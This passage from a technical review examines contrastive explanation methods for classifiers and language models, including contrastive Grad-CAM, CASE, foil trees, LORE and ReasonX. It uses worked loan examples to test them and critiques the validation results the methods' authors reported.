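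In Wang and Wang's main example, a network gave a photograph of a bird a probability of 0.22 for "black-footed albatross" and 0.73 for "northern fulmar". Blurring the regions that Grad-CAM marked as counting against "albatross" lowered the probability of "albatross" to 0.01, when it should have raised it. Most of the bird supported both species, but it supported the fulmar more. When Wang and Wang blurred the regions that their own method marked as counting against "albatross", the probability rose to 0.84.

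Their method subtracts a weighted average of the other classes' attributions. For feature k and class A, it calculates

φₖ(s_A) − Σ α_B φₖ(s_B), where α_B = p_B / (1 − p_A)

The sum runs over every class B other than A, and p is the probability the model gives a class. The weights α_B add up to 1, and the most likely of these classes get the largest weights. In the example's explanation of "fulmar", "albatross" has a weight of 0.22 / 0.27, or about 0.82, and the other species share the rest.

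Applying a gradient-based method to the softmax probability of A, rather than to A's score, makes it unnecessary to calculate this sum. This works because a small increase in A's score raises p_A at a rate of p_A(1 − p_A), while a small increase in B's score lowers it at a rate of p_A p_B. Dividing both rates by p_A(1 − p_A) gives the weights in the formula, 1 for A and −α_B for B.

Eriksson and colleagues tested three claims from this work with their own code. The first was that changing pixels according to the contrastive explanation affects a class's probability and the network's accuracy, whereas changing them according to the ordinary explanation mostly affects the class's score. They confirmed this on nine networks, but only after correcting an equation and learning from the original researchers that the pixel changes were three times as large as the paper stated.

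The second claim was that the contrastive heatmaps mark the regions that determine which of the leading classes the model predicts. To test this, both teams blurred everything except the regions that a heatmap marked as supporting the second most likely bird species, then measured that species' share of the top two classes' combined probability. In the reproduction, the share was 0.29 for the unblurred photographs, 0.46 with ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.76 with the contrastive version. The original study reported 0.29, 0.41 and 0.78.

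The third claim was that the technique extends easily to other methods. It worked with one other variant of Grad-CAM, but FullGrad gave only negative values until the researchers normalised them. On vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, most Grad-CAM heatmaps were meaningless with or without the contrast. A method based on attention did better. In one photograph, it marked the rice for one dish and the noodles for another.

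The reproduction's heatmaps did not look like the originals. Their negative regions were much larger, which contradicts the original paper's statement that ordinary explanations are mostly positive. The original paper did not describe how the heatmaps were drawn, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Eriksson and colleagues also point out that the numerical results are unsurprising, since a method that explains the probability should do well on tests that measure the probability.

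Still, blurring the regions where the two classes' attributions differed changed the balance between the two species, so the network did respond to those regions differently for each. Grad-CAM therefore did not ignore the class, since subtracting one class's attributions from the other's would then have left nothing useful. This is the closest any of these studies comes to addressing the 2018 objection, but it shows only that a region supports one species more than the other, not what the network detects there.

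The benefit also depends on the model being undecided. Both studies used images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. When Eriksson and colleagues tested the remaining images, keeping only the supporting regions gave almost the same result with ordinary and contrastive Grad-CAM (0.981 and 0.979). Contrastive Grad-CAM was still somewhat better at finding regions that counted against the class.

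Combining all the other classes into one contrast can even remove the feature that decides the outcome. Take the second bank from the previous section, whose model uses only income. For an applicant who earns 30 thousand euros, the scores are 30 for a refusal, 40 for a small loan and 30 for a large loan. The two losing classes are equally likely, so each has a weight of one half. An additional thousand euros raises the three scores by 1, 2 and 3 points. The contrastive gradient for the small loan is therefore

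2 − (½ × 1 + ½ × 3) = 0

Income gets no importance because more of it makes a refusal less likely and a large loan more likely, and the two effects cancel out. Comparing the small loan with one foil at a time gives the right directions, +1 against the refusal and −1 against the large loan, but no thresholds. Wang and Wang acknowledge that their explanations are still only heatmaps. The lack of thresholds may matter little for photographs, since a brightness threshold for one pixel would rarely mean much, but a threshold may be exactly what a loan applicant wants to know.

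### Removing the direction that classes share

CASE takes a different approach. For each class, Williamson and colleagues find the three classes that the network most often confuses with it and average their gradients. They then remove from the class's own gradient whatever lies along that average direction. If g_A is the gradient for class A and ḡ is the average gradient of the confused classes, what remains is

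g_A − (g_A · ḡ / ‖ḡ‖²) ḡ

In the previous section's first example, the gradients were (4, 2, 1) for A and (4, 1.5, 0.1) for B. With B as the only confused class, CASE's formula gives about (−0.18, 0.43, 0.90), close to the difference attributions of (0, 0.5, 0.9). The first feature, which has a gradient of 4 for both classes, drops to nearly zero.

However, CASE's formula removes everything along the shared direction, including evidence with the opposite sign. Suppose the gradients are (1, 0.5) for A and (−1, 0.5) for B, and both features have a value of 1. The first feature supports A and counts against B, while the second supports both equally. Subtracting gives (2, 0), which correctly assigns the whole contrast to the first feature. CASE's formula gives (0.4, 0.8), which ranks the second feature first even though it does not separate the classes. A feature with opposite effects on two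 classes is the simplest case of the 2018 objection, and here the correction makes that feature less visible.

If two gradients pointed in exactly the same or exactly opposite directions, nothing would be left. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 heatmaps and found no remainder close to zero, but this check would not reveal a partial loss like the one in the example. CASE also chooses its foils based on the network's past confusions, so the foil may not be the class a user has in mind.

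The researchers tested whether CASE's heatmaps still mark important regions by erasing the top 5 percent of pixels and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. On ConvNeXt, the drop was 0.21 for CASE, against 0.17 for both Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM. The differences on DenseNet and ResNet were not significant. On VGG, LayerCAM and Score-CAM did better, with drops of 0.15 against CASE's 0.13. The smaller drop need not count against CASE, since erasing evidence that two classes share can reduce confidence without helping to explain why one scored higher than the other.

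Contrast-CAT, proposed by Han and colleagues, compares inputs instead of classes. From the network's internal activations for the text being explained, it subtracts the activations for a reference text to which the model gives almost no probability of the class. To explain why "It is very slow" is a negative review, it uses positive texts such as "It is a whole lot of fun". It repeats this with 30 reference texts and averages the explanations that do best in a word-removal test. The result is again a list of signed numbers.

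### One word rather than another

The need for a foil is especially clear in language models, because they choose each word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) asked why GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary explanation gives most weight to "from", which helps explain the "-ing" ending but fits "crying" and "walking" just as well. "Dog" stands out when the foil is "crying", and "stop" stands out when it is "walking".

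Three existing methods were made contrastive by applying each to the difference between the two output words' scores. One multiplies the gradient by the input, and another erases each input word in turn and records the change. Both show which output word an input word favours. The third sums the absolute values of the gradient, so even its contrastive form doesn't show which output word is favoured.

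Yin and Neubig tested explanations on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word, so the word that decides the answer is known. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive explanations generally ranked the deciding word higher than ordinary explanations did. Ordinary explanations did not always do better than random numbers. The advantage of contrastive explanations tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the predicted word.

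They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4 percent of the time without an explanation. Using the gradient-times-input method, they were right 64.0 percent of the time with ordinary explanations and 65.6 percent with contrastive ones. The corresponding figures for the erasure method were 63.1 and 64.6 percent. The improvements from ordinary to contrastive explanations were statistically significant but small.

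A foil matters less when there are few classes. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) measured how closely ordinary and contrastive explanations of text classifiers agree. On two sets of positive and negative sentences, the correlation was above 0.99. On biographies from five medical occupations and articles about eight classes of animals, the rank correlations ranged from 0.88 to 0.99 for RoBERTa, 0.70 to 0.86 for GPT-2, and 0.38 to 0.79 for T5. The two explanations were more alike when the model was more certain of its answer, particularly with RoBERTa, which fits what Eriksson and colleagues saw with images.

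These correlations do not show that a method is insensitive to the class. If it gave both classes the same attributions, subtracting them would leave nothing to correlate. If the attributions are exactly opposite, as in the two-class loan example, subtracting them doubles each value and keeps the order, so a correlation near 1 is expected. The correlation can also be near 1 because the foil's attributions are small.

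Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used the difference between two tokens' scores to study why language models fail at realistic tasks. They collected 926 failures in following instructions, acting as an agent, mathematics and programming. In each, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have corrected the response. They found a clear pair in only about 200 cases.

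Two of the researchers then judged by eye whether the attributions explained the error. In most cases outside mathematics, the attributions to the input were enough to explain it. One small model used a comma after being told not to, and the word "commas" in the instruction had not pushed it away from that choice. In a larger model from the same family, the word clearly did. In a separate test, masking an average of about two of the highest-ranked tokens was enough to stop the model from preferring the wrong token.

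Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained, even after the researchers traced the attributions through the model's layers. In one, a model calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20 correctly wrote "1.4" but then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. Attributions can show which earlier tokens made the 0 more likely, but the mistake lay in how the model combined the numbers.

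## Tests of a rule-based method: foil trees

Subtracting one class's attributions from another's can show which features separate the two classes, but it gives no thresholds and can hide conditions that matter only in combination. Van der Waa and colleagues designed foil trees to show both the thresholds and these combinations. The method needs only the model's predictions, so it works with any classifier.

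### Eight steps from question to answer

Van der Waa and colleagues divide the method into eight steps:

1. Run the model on the input to get the fact.
2. Identify the foil. The user can name it, or the method can take the model's second most likely class.
3. Collect a local data set. The cases can come from existing data, or the method can generate them, for example from a normal distribution or from each feature's own distribution. The model then classifies each case.
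4. Train a decision tree to separate the cases in the foil class from all the others. Cases that resemble the input count for more.
5. Find the fact-leaf, which is the leaf that the input itself falls into.
6. Find a foil-leaf. Of all the leaves that the tree assigns to the foil class, the method picks the one with the fewest decision nodes between it and the fact-leaf.
7. Remove the conditions that the paths to the two leaves share, and merge any remaining conditions on the same feature.
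8. Put the remaining conditions into words.

### Two questions about one loan

The bank in the earlier example decides on income alone, refusing applicants who earn up to 20 thousand euros and giving large loans to those who earn more than 40 thousand. If it also requires a debt of at most 10 thousand for a large loan, applicants who earn enough but owe too much get a small one. One applicant earns 30 thousand and owes 15 thousand, so the model gives them a small loan.

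The applicant asks, "Why not a large loan?" The method generates similar applicants, runs the model on them and labels each one "large" or "not large". With enough cases on both sides of each threshold, the tree has three leaves:

- income at most 40: not large
- income above 40, debt above 10: not large
- income above 40, debt at most 10: large

The applicant falls into the leaf for incomes of at most 40 thousand, and only one leaf is labelled "large". The paths to these two leaves have no condition in common. The answer is therefore that the applicant would need an income above 40 thousand and a debt of at most 10 thousand.

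The applicant then asks, "Why was I not refused?" The foil is now "refusal", so the method trains a new tree with one test. Only applicants who earn at most 20 thousand are refused. The answer is that the applicant's income would have to be at most 20 thousand for a refusal.

Income appears in both answers, but with different thresholds and in opposite directions. Debt appears only in the answer about the large loan.

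SHAP values for the same applicant show what the rules add. Suppose that a third of applicants fall into each income band, that half owe more than 10 thousand, and that income and debt are independent. The average output for a small loan is then 1/2. Revealing the income first raises this average to 1, and the debt then adds nothing. Revealing the debt first raises it to 2/3, because people with that much debt get a small loan at any income above 20 thousand, and the income then adds the last 1/3. Averaging over the two orders gives 5/12 for income and 1/12 for debt. The same calculation gives the table's values for the other classes.

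| Attribution | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Small loan | +5/12 | +1/12 |
| Refusal | −1/3 | 0 |
| Large loan | −1/12 | −1/12 |
| Small loan minus refusal | +3/4 | +1/12 |
| Small loan minus large loan | +1/2 | +1/6 |

As with the original tiers, income's difference attribution is positive for both questions and does not show which way income would have to change. Debt gets +1/12 in the comparison with a refusal because a high debt rules out a large loan and so makes a small one more likely on average. However, no amount of debt leads to a refusal at this bank, and the tree for refusals does not test debt.

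The example favours the method because the bank's own rules test one feature at a time, so a small tree can match them. The tree's thresholds are still estimates. If the nearest generated incomes on either side of the boundary are 38 and 44 thousand, a program that places thresholds halfway between neighbouring values will report 41 thousand instead of 40.

Step 7 in van der Waa and colleagues' list removes every decision node that lies above both leaves. Read literally, it would remove the income test from the tree for large loans and leave only the condition on debt. In their conclusion, they instead start from the node where the two paths split and keep the conditions that hold for the foil-leaf but not for the fact-leaf. This version keeps "income above 40" and gives the right answer.

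In *Privacy-Preserving Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, Veugen, Kamphorst and Marcus (2022) developed a cryptographic version of the method for models that must stay secret. They also start from the node where the paths split, but they drop any condition that the input already meets. If the applicant owed only 5 thousand, for example, the answer about the large loan would shrink to "income above 40", which leaves out that their debt has to stay low.

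### What the validation measured

Van der Waa and colleagues tested the method on three small data sets: 150 iris flowers of three species, a set of diabetes records, and the records of 297 heart patients. They trained four models on each: a random forest (many decision trees that vote), a logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM) and a neural network. The foil was always the second most likely class.

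The length of an explanation is the number of conditions left after merging, so "above 20 and at most 40" counts as one. Accuracy is the foil tree's F1 score against the true classes, and fidelity is its F1 score against the model's output. The table also gives the model's own F1 score.

| Data set | Model | Model's F1 score | Mean length | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Random forest | 0.93 | 1.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
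| Iris | Logistic regression | 0.93 | 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Iris | SVM | 0.93 | 1.37 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Iris | Neural network | 0.97 | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Diabetes | Random forest | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Diabetes | Logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Diabetes | SVM | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Diabetes | Neural network | 1.00 | 1.66 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Heart disease | Random forest | 0.94 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
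| Heart disease | Logistic regression | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Heart disease | SVM | 1.00 | 1.19 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Heart disease | Neural network | 1.00 | 1.56 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Explanations average 1.33 conditions across the 12 rows, with a mean fidelity of 0.93 and a mean accuracy of 0.92. No model took more than about a tenth of a second per explanation.

The researchers compare these lengths with the total number of features, the length of a complete ranked list. But anyone can shorten a ranked list by showing only the top feature, so brevity alone is not an advantage of rules. The value of a short rule depends on whether its few conditions are the right ones.

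A fidelity of 0.93 is also hard to judge without knowing how well a trivial tree would do. The diabetes data contain 500 patients without diabetes and 268 with it. A tree that put everyone in the larger class would have an F1 score of 0.79 for that class, and one that put everyone in the smaller class would score 0.52 for that class. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes reporting whether a surrogate does better than such a reference, in addition to how closely it matches the model. The foil trees' scores on the diabetes data are clearly above both references.

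### Perfect scores on the diabetes data

All four diabetes models have an F1 score of 1.00, which is implausibly good for this data set. Aich, Murshed and colleagues (2026), in *A copula based supervised filter for feature selection*, trained four common types of model on the same data, including a random forest and a logistic regression. When those models used all the inputs, their F1 scores were between 0.77 and 0.78.

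A possible cause is that Van der Waa and colleagues left the label among the inputs, which would have let the models simply copy the answer. They count nine features, but Sigillito's description of the data set, *diabetes* (2014), lists only eight inputs, such as blood glucose, age and body mass index. The ninth column is the label, which records whether the patient tested positive.

The paper does not settle whether this inference is right. The researchers may have miscounted the features in the text without making the same mistake in the experiment. But other details fit the inference. Three quite different models have identical results for length, accuracy and fidelity, which might happen if all three reproduced the label, since their foil trees would then have learned from the same answers. An average length close to one would also make sense, because a single condition on the label would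 separate the classes. However, three of the four heart disease models also score 1.00, and the feature count there doesn't help explain why.

Whatever the cause, a model with a perfect score gives every test case its true class, so accuracy and fidelity must be equal, as they are in seven of the 12 rows. In the other five, the average length is 1.49, the fidelity 0.92 and the accuracy 0.90. The main results therefore do not depend on the suspicious rows, but four of the five remaining models classify irises, one of the easiest standard tasks.

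### Questions without an answer

For three of the diabetes models, the average length is below one because some explanations had no conditions. An average of 0.98 would mean that about 2 percent of patients got no explanation, assuming all the other explanations had one condition. The percentage would be higher if some had two or more.

Van der Waa and colleagues do not say why the method found no difference in these cases. One possible reason is that the local data set contained no examples of the foil class. Suppose the method generates only applicants who earn between 22 and 38 thousand euros. The bank's model gives all of them a small loan, so the tree has only one leaf. The tree agrees with the model for every generated applicant but cannot answer either of the applicant's questions.

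*ReasonX* (2026) reports the same problem with a later method that also extracts rules from trees. If the generated cases do not cross the model's decision boundary, there is no contrastive rule to find, even if the surrogate's fidelity is high. Generating cases over a wider range can help. When Veugen and colleagues tried different ranges, narrow ones often produced too few cases of some classes, but wide ones made the tree less faithful near the input.

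An explanation can also be empty because the tree makes an error. If the tree wrongly puts the input in a leaf of the foil class, the fact-leaf and the nearest foil-leaf are the same leaf, so removing their shared conditions leaves none.

### The larger validation in Robeer's thesis

Marcel Robeer, one of the method's developers, also evaluated it in his master's thesis, *Contrastive Explanation for Machine Learning* (2018). The explanations had 1.19 conditions on average, compared with 5.37 for their non-contrastive counterparts, and each took an average of 60 milliseconds. The foil trees had a fidelity of 94 percent and an accuracy of 88 percent. The thesis also includes a user study with 121 people.

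The comparison of lengths is more informative than the one in the paper because it measures how much the contrast itself shortens an explanation. The reduction is 78 percent. Much of this comes from removing conditions that fact and foil share, which should be left out under Lipton's account. But as the example of the two matching features showed, a shared condition can also make the remaining ones true, and if we only count conditions, omitting it still looks like an improvement.

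### A flower with the wrong name

Van der Waa and colleagues print one explanation in full, as a dialogue about an iris that the model classifies as a setosa. The user asks why it is not a versicolor. The system replies that for a versicolor, the petal width should be at most 0.8 cm and the sepal width above 3.3 cm. (Sepals are the outer, leaf-like parts of a flower.)

The measurements contradict this answer. Petal width ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 cm in the 50 setosas and from 1.0 to 1.8 cm in the 50 versicolors, so every setosa meets the condition on petal width and no versicolor does. Of the 150 flowers, 31 meet both conditions, and all 31 are setosas.

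Most likely, the two names are swapped, and the conditions describe what would make a versicolor a setosa. An example in the README of Robeer's software package, *Contrastive and counterfactual explanations for machine learning (ML)*, supports this. In it, a random forest classifies a flower as a setosa instead of a versicolor because its sepal length is at most 6.517 cm and its petal width at most 0.868 cm. The petal width threshold is close to the one in the dialogue, but in the README the narrow petals belong to the setosa.

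The README also suggests another possible cause of the error. Its conditions describe the fact, while the sentence in the dialogue is about the foil, so inserting a setosa's conditions into a sentence about versicolors would have produced the same mistake.

The README's explanation of the foil has a problem. Robeer writes that the model would have answered "versicolor" if both measurements had been above their thresholds (and mistakenly calls the sepal length "sepal width"). But only eight of the 50 versicolors have sepals longer than 6.517 cm. An input can leave a class that requires two conditions by failing just one of them.

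Reversing the fact's conditions can also leave out a condition the foil requires. In the tree for large loans, the fact-leaf has the single condition "income at most 40". Its reverse, "income above 40", omits the applicant's debt, which would still prevent a large loan. An explanation of what would produce the foil therefore has to use the foil-leaf's conditions.

With the names swapped, the dialogue is true of the data but includes an unnecessary condition. A petal width of at most 0.8 cm is enough to pick out all 50 setosas, and 19 of them fail the condition on sepal width. The model may have treated flowers with narrow sepals differently, but nothing in the data requires this.

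The fidelity score could not have caught these mistakes, which are in the wording of the explanations. It compares the tree's outputs with the model's, but doesn't check the sentence shown to the user, which a template builds from part of the tree.

### Separating the foil from everything else

Early in their paper, van der Waa and colleagues propose training a model to distinguish the fact from the foil, but the tree they train distinguishes the foil from all other classes. The two tasks are the same when there are two classes, but can give different answers when there are three.

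Suppose the bank refuses an applicant who earns 15 thousand euros and owes 5 thousand, and the applicant asks why they did not get a small loan. A tree for small loans has to recognise middle incomes as well as high incomes with high debts. It might have these leaves:

- income at most 20: not small
- income above 20 and at most 40: small
- income above 40, debt above 10: small
- income above 40, debt at most 10: not small

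The nearest foil-leaf covers middle incomes, so the answer is that the applicant's income would have to be above 20 thousand and at most 40 thousand. The upper limit does not help explain the refusal. It appears because the tree also has to separate small loans from large ones. A tree trained only on refusals and small loans would not need this limit.

The longer answer correctly describes how to get a small loan and not a large one, since this applicant would get a large loan with an income of 45 thousand. But the applicant asked what separates a small loan from a refusal, and the lower threshold is enough to answer that.

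Swapping fact and foil also changes the answer. The earlier applicant, who got a small loan and asked why they were not refused, learned that refusal would require an income of at most 20 thousand. Reversing that condition gives an income above 20 thousand, without the upper limit that the refused applicant sees. Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry. They treat the foil as the class of interest and compare everything else with it, so each question requires its own tree.

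### The nearest leaf and the second most likely class

The number of decision nodes between two leaves has no fixed relation to how much an input would have to change. For example, suppose an applicant earns 41 thousand euros, owes 1 thousand and gets a large loan. In the tree for small loans, the nearest foil-leaf differs from the fact-leaf only in the test of debt. The method's explanation is therefore that the applicant's debt would have to be above 10 thousand, an increase of more than 9 thousand. But the applicant would also have got a small loan if their income were just 1 thousand lower.

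Van der Waa and colleagues also point out that the nearest foil-leaf may cover only a few cases or misclassify many of them. They suggest treating the tree as a graph, giving each connection a weight and choosing the foil-leaf whose path has the lowest total weight. In their experiments every connection has a weight of one, so the method simply chooses the nearest leaf. If more accurate parts of the tree had lower weights, the method could choose a better leaf farther away over a poor one nearby. The explanations might become longer, but they would hold in more cases.

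Robeer's software package offers three other ways to choose a foil-leaf. One chooses the leaf with the most cases of the foil class, another chooses the most informative leaf, based on how mixed the classes in each leaf are, and the third chooses at random. Weights based on accuracy would not help the applicant who earns 41 thousand, because every leaf in that tree is perfectly accurate. Helping this applicant would require a weight based on how far the feature values have to move.

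The default foil has a similar weakness, because the model's second most likely class may not be the one the user has in mind. The bank's model has no second most likely class, since it outputs 1 for one tier and 0 for the others. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, call such foils "model-centric" and argue that they may not match how people think about a task. Van der Waa and colleagues also recognise the problem, and suggest that users name the foil, which the software allows, or that the system learn from feedback which foil people mean in each situation.

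### What high fidelity leaves open

A tree can match a model's predictions for every iris in the data and still use the wrong feature. Setosa petals are at most 1.9 cm long and those of the other two species are at least 3.0 cm, so a model could recognise setosas by petal length alone. A tree that tests whether petal width is at most 0.8 cm would agree with that model on all 150 flowers. But the tree's explanation of why a flower is a setosa and not a versicolor would be based on petal width, which the model doesn't use.

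How the method collects its local data set affects whether this can happen. If it samples real flowers, long petals are nearly always wide, and the tree has little basis for choosing between the two features. If it generates each feature separately, some of the artificial flowers have short, wide petals, and the model's predictions for them show that only length matters. However, there may be no real irises like that, in which case the tree is partly fitted to the model's predictions on inputs that never occur. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* therefore treats the validity of the generated cases as a separate question from fidelity.

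It also shows that fidelity depends on where one measures it. In one of its experiments, most of the sampled cases lay farther from the explained input, where the surrogate agreed with the model more closely, so the average understated the error near the input. The paper recommends checking the error at the explained input as well. This matters for foil trees because their training gives extra weight to cases near the input, while van der Waa and colleagues measured fidelity on the whole test set. A tree could score well on that set and still have a poor threshold near the input, or score badly and have a good one.

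Studies of other surrogates have found a similar gap between matching a model's outputs and explaining it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined whether open language models can stand in for closed ones. It found that two models can make matching predictions without giving matching attributions, and that similar internal mechanisms do not guarantee matching attributions either.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates imitated a network closely but missed the small part of its behaviour that made it more accurate than simpler models. In several cases, the surrogates predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

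Changing the input to meet the conditions in a foil tree's explanation, then running the model again, tests the explanation more directly than fidelity does. If the explanation cites petal width but the model identifies setosas by petal length, widening the petals will not change the prediction, which shows that the explanation is wrong. Van der Waa and colleagues do not report this test.

Neither Robeer's validation nor the one in the paper tests the rules against a comparison of feature rankings. Such a test would require computing both kinds of explanation for the same inputs and counting how often a feature ranked equally for both classes appears in the rules with a different threshold or direction.

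## Tests of other rule extractors: LORE, ReasonX and rules for comparing two models

The developers of foil trees did not test whether changing an input to meet the rule's conditions changes the model's answer. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues ran this test on LORE, another method that trains a small tree near one input. LORE's trees matched the models almost perfectly on the cases it had generated, but only about 59 percent of the changes its rules recommended made the model switch class.

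### LORE: one rule and its counter-rules

LORE explains models with two classes. One of its test data sets had three levels of reoffending risk, so Guidotti and colleagues merged "low" and "medium" into one class.

A foil tree can't answer a question if its local data set contains no cases of the foil class. LORE makes this unlikely by running a genetic algorithm twice, once to find cases that the model puts in the same class as the input, and once to find cases it puts in the other class. Each run starts with several hundred copies of the input. In each round, the algorithm keeps the best candidates, swaps some feature values between pairs of them, and replaces others with values drawn at random from the data. It scores each candidate as follows:

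score = (1 if the model gives it the wanted class) + (1 − its distance from the input) − (1 if it is identical to the input)

The distance ranges from 0 to 1, so a candidate of the wanted class that differs from the input scores at least 1, and more if it is close to the input. After ten rounds, the two runs together produce about 1,000 cases, many near the boundary between the classes. LORE then trains a decision tree on the model's predictions for these cases.

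In one of the paper's examples, a clerk aged 22 with an income of 800 is denied a loan. The path through the tree gives the rule "if the age is at most 25, the job is clerk and the income is at most 900, then deny". Four other paths lead to a loan:

| Path to a loan | Conditions the clerk fails |
|---|---|
| Age at most 25, clerk, income above 900 | 1 |
| Age above 17 and at most 25, other job | 1 |
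| Age above 25, other job, income at most 1,500 | 2 |
| Age above 25, income above 1,500 | 2 |

LORE keeps the paths with the fewest failed conditions, here the first two, and presents them as counter-rules.

A foil tree would remove the conditions that the two rules share, leaving only "income above 900". LORE prints the whole counter-rule, including the age and job that the clerk already has. The explanation is longer, but it keeps the conditions under which the threshold holds. In the earlier example of two features that must match, LORE would give two complete counter-rules for the input (1, 1): "the first is 1 and the second is 0" and "the first is 0 and the second is 1".

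Counting failed conditions also works better than counting the decision nodes between two leaves. For the applicant who earned 41 thousand euros and owed 1 thousand, LORE would report two routes to a small loan, because the applicant fails only one condition on each. One is a debt above 10 thousand, which was the only route the foil tree gave, and the other is an income of at most 40 thousand. But LORE would not show that the second route needs a much smaller change, because it counts each failed condition as one, however far the input is from meeting it.

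Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on data about income, reoffending and credit, with three types of model on each dataset. The table shows how well the trees agreed with the models, averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and model. The first three rows are F1 scores and the other two are shares of cases.

| Where the tree and the model were compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All generated cases | 0.993 |
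| Generated cases that the rule covers | 0.959 |
| Generated cases that the counter-rules cover | 0.756 |
| The input being explained | 0.962 |
| The input after the recommended change | 0.588 |

The first figure is inflated because the trees learned from those same cases. Agreement is much lower for the counter-rules, the part that answers a contrastive question. This may be partly because LORE changes the input as little as possible. If the rule requires an income above 900 but the model's real threshold is 920, an income of 901 satisfies the rule without changing the decision. Four simpler ways of generating the cases scored lower on this test, between 0.35 and 0.50.

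The researchers also compared LORE's trees with LIME's linear formulas. In six of the nine combinations, the tree matched the model's class for the explained input more often than the formula did. LIME did better with the neural networks on two data sets and, very slightly, with one support vector machine. A tree can therefore imitate a model locally at least as well as a formula can, but the comparison did not test whether either one identifies what separates the classes.

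### ReasonX: solving for the closest contrasting case

LORE selects counter-rules without input on which changes are possible for the person asking. *ReasonX* describes a system that lets users specify those changes. The system represents each path through a tree as a set of linear inequalities, adds the user's knowledge as further inequalities, and solves them all together.

Take the applicant from the previous section who earns 30 thousand euros, owes 15 thousand and asks why they did not get a large loan. Let i be the income and d the debt of a hypothetical applicant who does get one, both in thousands. The tree's only path to a large loan gives

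i > 40 and d ≤ 10

Suppose the applicant can pay off at most 7 thousand. The user then adds d ≥ 8, which leaves a debt between 8 and 10 thousand and an income above 40 thousand. If the debt cannot change, the user adds d = 15 instead. The inequalities then have no solution, so a higher income alone would not be enough. Users can also link the two applicants, for instance by requiring the hypothetical one to be no younger than the real one.

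ReasonX finds the closest contrasting case by minimising the total change across all features, with each feature scaled so that its full range counts as 1. It can also minimise the largest single change instead. Here, the closest case has a debt of 10 thousand and an income just above 40 thousand. Because there is no smallest number above 40, the program replaces "above 40" with "at least 40 plus a small amount".

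ReasonX solves this problem separately for each path to the other class and reports the distances. It would show both paths to a small loan for the applicant with 41 thousand in income and 1 thousand in debt. If incomes span 100 thousand euros and debts span 50 thousand, lowering the income to 40 thousand is a change of 0.01, while raising the debt above 10 thousand is a change of about 0.18.

The smallest change that alters a prediction is not always a sensible one. In a demonstration on census data, ReasonX looked for the smallest change that would lead a decision tree to predict a high income for a 19-year-old, with age held fixed. The change it found was to raise capital gain from zero to about $5,119.

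The ReasonX researchers tested the system on five data sets, four about credit and one about income. They used it in three ways: to explain a decision tree directly, to explain a more complex model through one global surrogate tree, and to explain that model through a separate local surrogate for each input. No tree was more than three tests deep. The table shows the results averaged over the five data sets.

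| | Tree explained directly | Global surrogate | Local surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | not applicable | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Share of inputs with a contrastive rule | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Conditions in the rule for the fact | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Conditions in a contrastive rule | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Contrastive rules per input | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

When ReasonX explained a tree directly, most of the missing answers were harmless, because the researchers asked why the tree had given each input its true class, and that question has no answer when the tree misclassified the input. For similar reasons, the global surrogates usually failed on inputs they classified differently from the model.

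The local surrogates failed for another reason. As with foil trees, a surrogate cannot yield a contrastive rule if the generated cases all fall on one side of the model's decision boundary. On the South German Credit data set, the local surrogates had a fidelity of 0.952 but yielded a contrastive rule for only 65 percent of inputs. The global surrogate for the same model had a fidelity of only 0.767 but yielded a rule for 77 percent.

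The way the researchers generated the cases probably made this worse. They varied the continuous features by up to one standard deviation and kept the others fixed. In South German Credit, only three of the 20 features are continuous, so the local trees could never use the other 17, however much the model relied on them. On Give Me Some Credit, where all ten features are continuous, the local surrogates had lower fidelity, 0.874, but yielded a contrastive rule for every input. The researchers suggest using LORE's method of generating cases instead.

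Another test compared ReasonX with DiCE, a program that searches for contrasting cases without a surrogate tree. On the income data, with the shallowest trees, ReasonX's closest cases were on average 0.065 away from the input, compared with 0.82 at best for DiCE. However, ReasonX measures the distance to the surrogate's boundary, and LORE's results show how often a model can disagree with its surrogate there. ReasonX can check a contrastive rule by running the model on 10,000 sampled points that satisfy it, but the comparison does not include the results of this check.

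Like LORE's tests, these experiments used only two classes, although the researchers say that extending to more classes is straightforward. With two classes, a single list of signed attributions already gives a contrast. The tests therefore provide little evidence about the harder case, in which a feature separates the fact from one foil at one threshold and from another foil at a different threshold.

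### Two models instead of two classes

Rules can also describe where two models differ. A bank that retrains its loan model, for example, may want to know which applicants would now get a different decision.

*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) proposes DeltaXplainer, a direct method for comparing two models. It runs both models on the same cases, labels each case "agree" or "disagree", and trains a decision tree on these labels. Each path to "disagree" becomes a rule. The researchers prefer rules because importance scores are not designed to pick out particular regions of the data and usually do not show how features interact. The developers of foil trees preferred rules for much the same reason.

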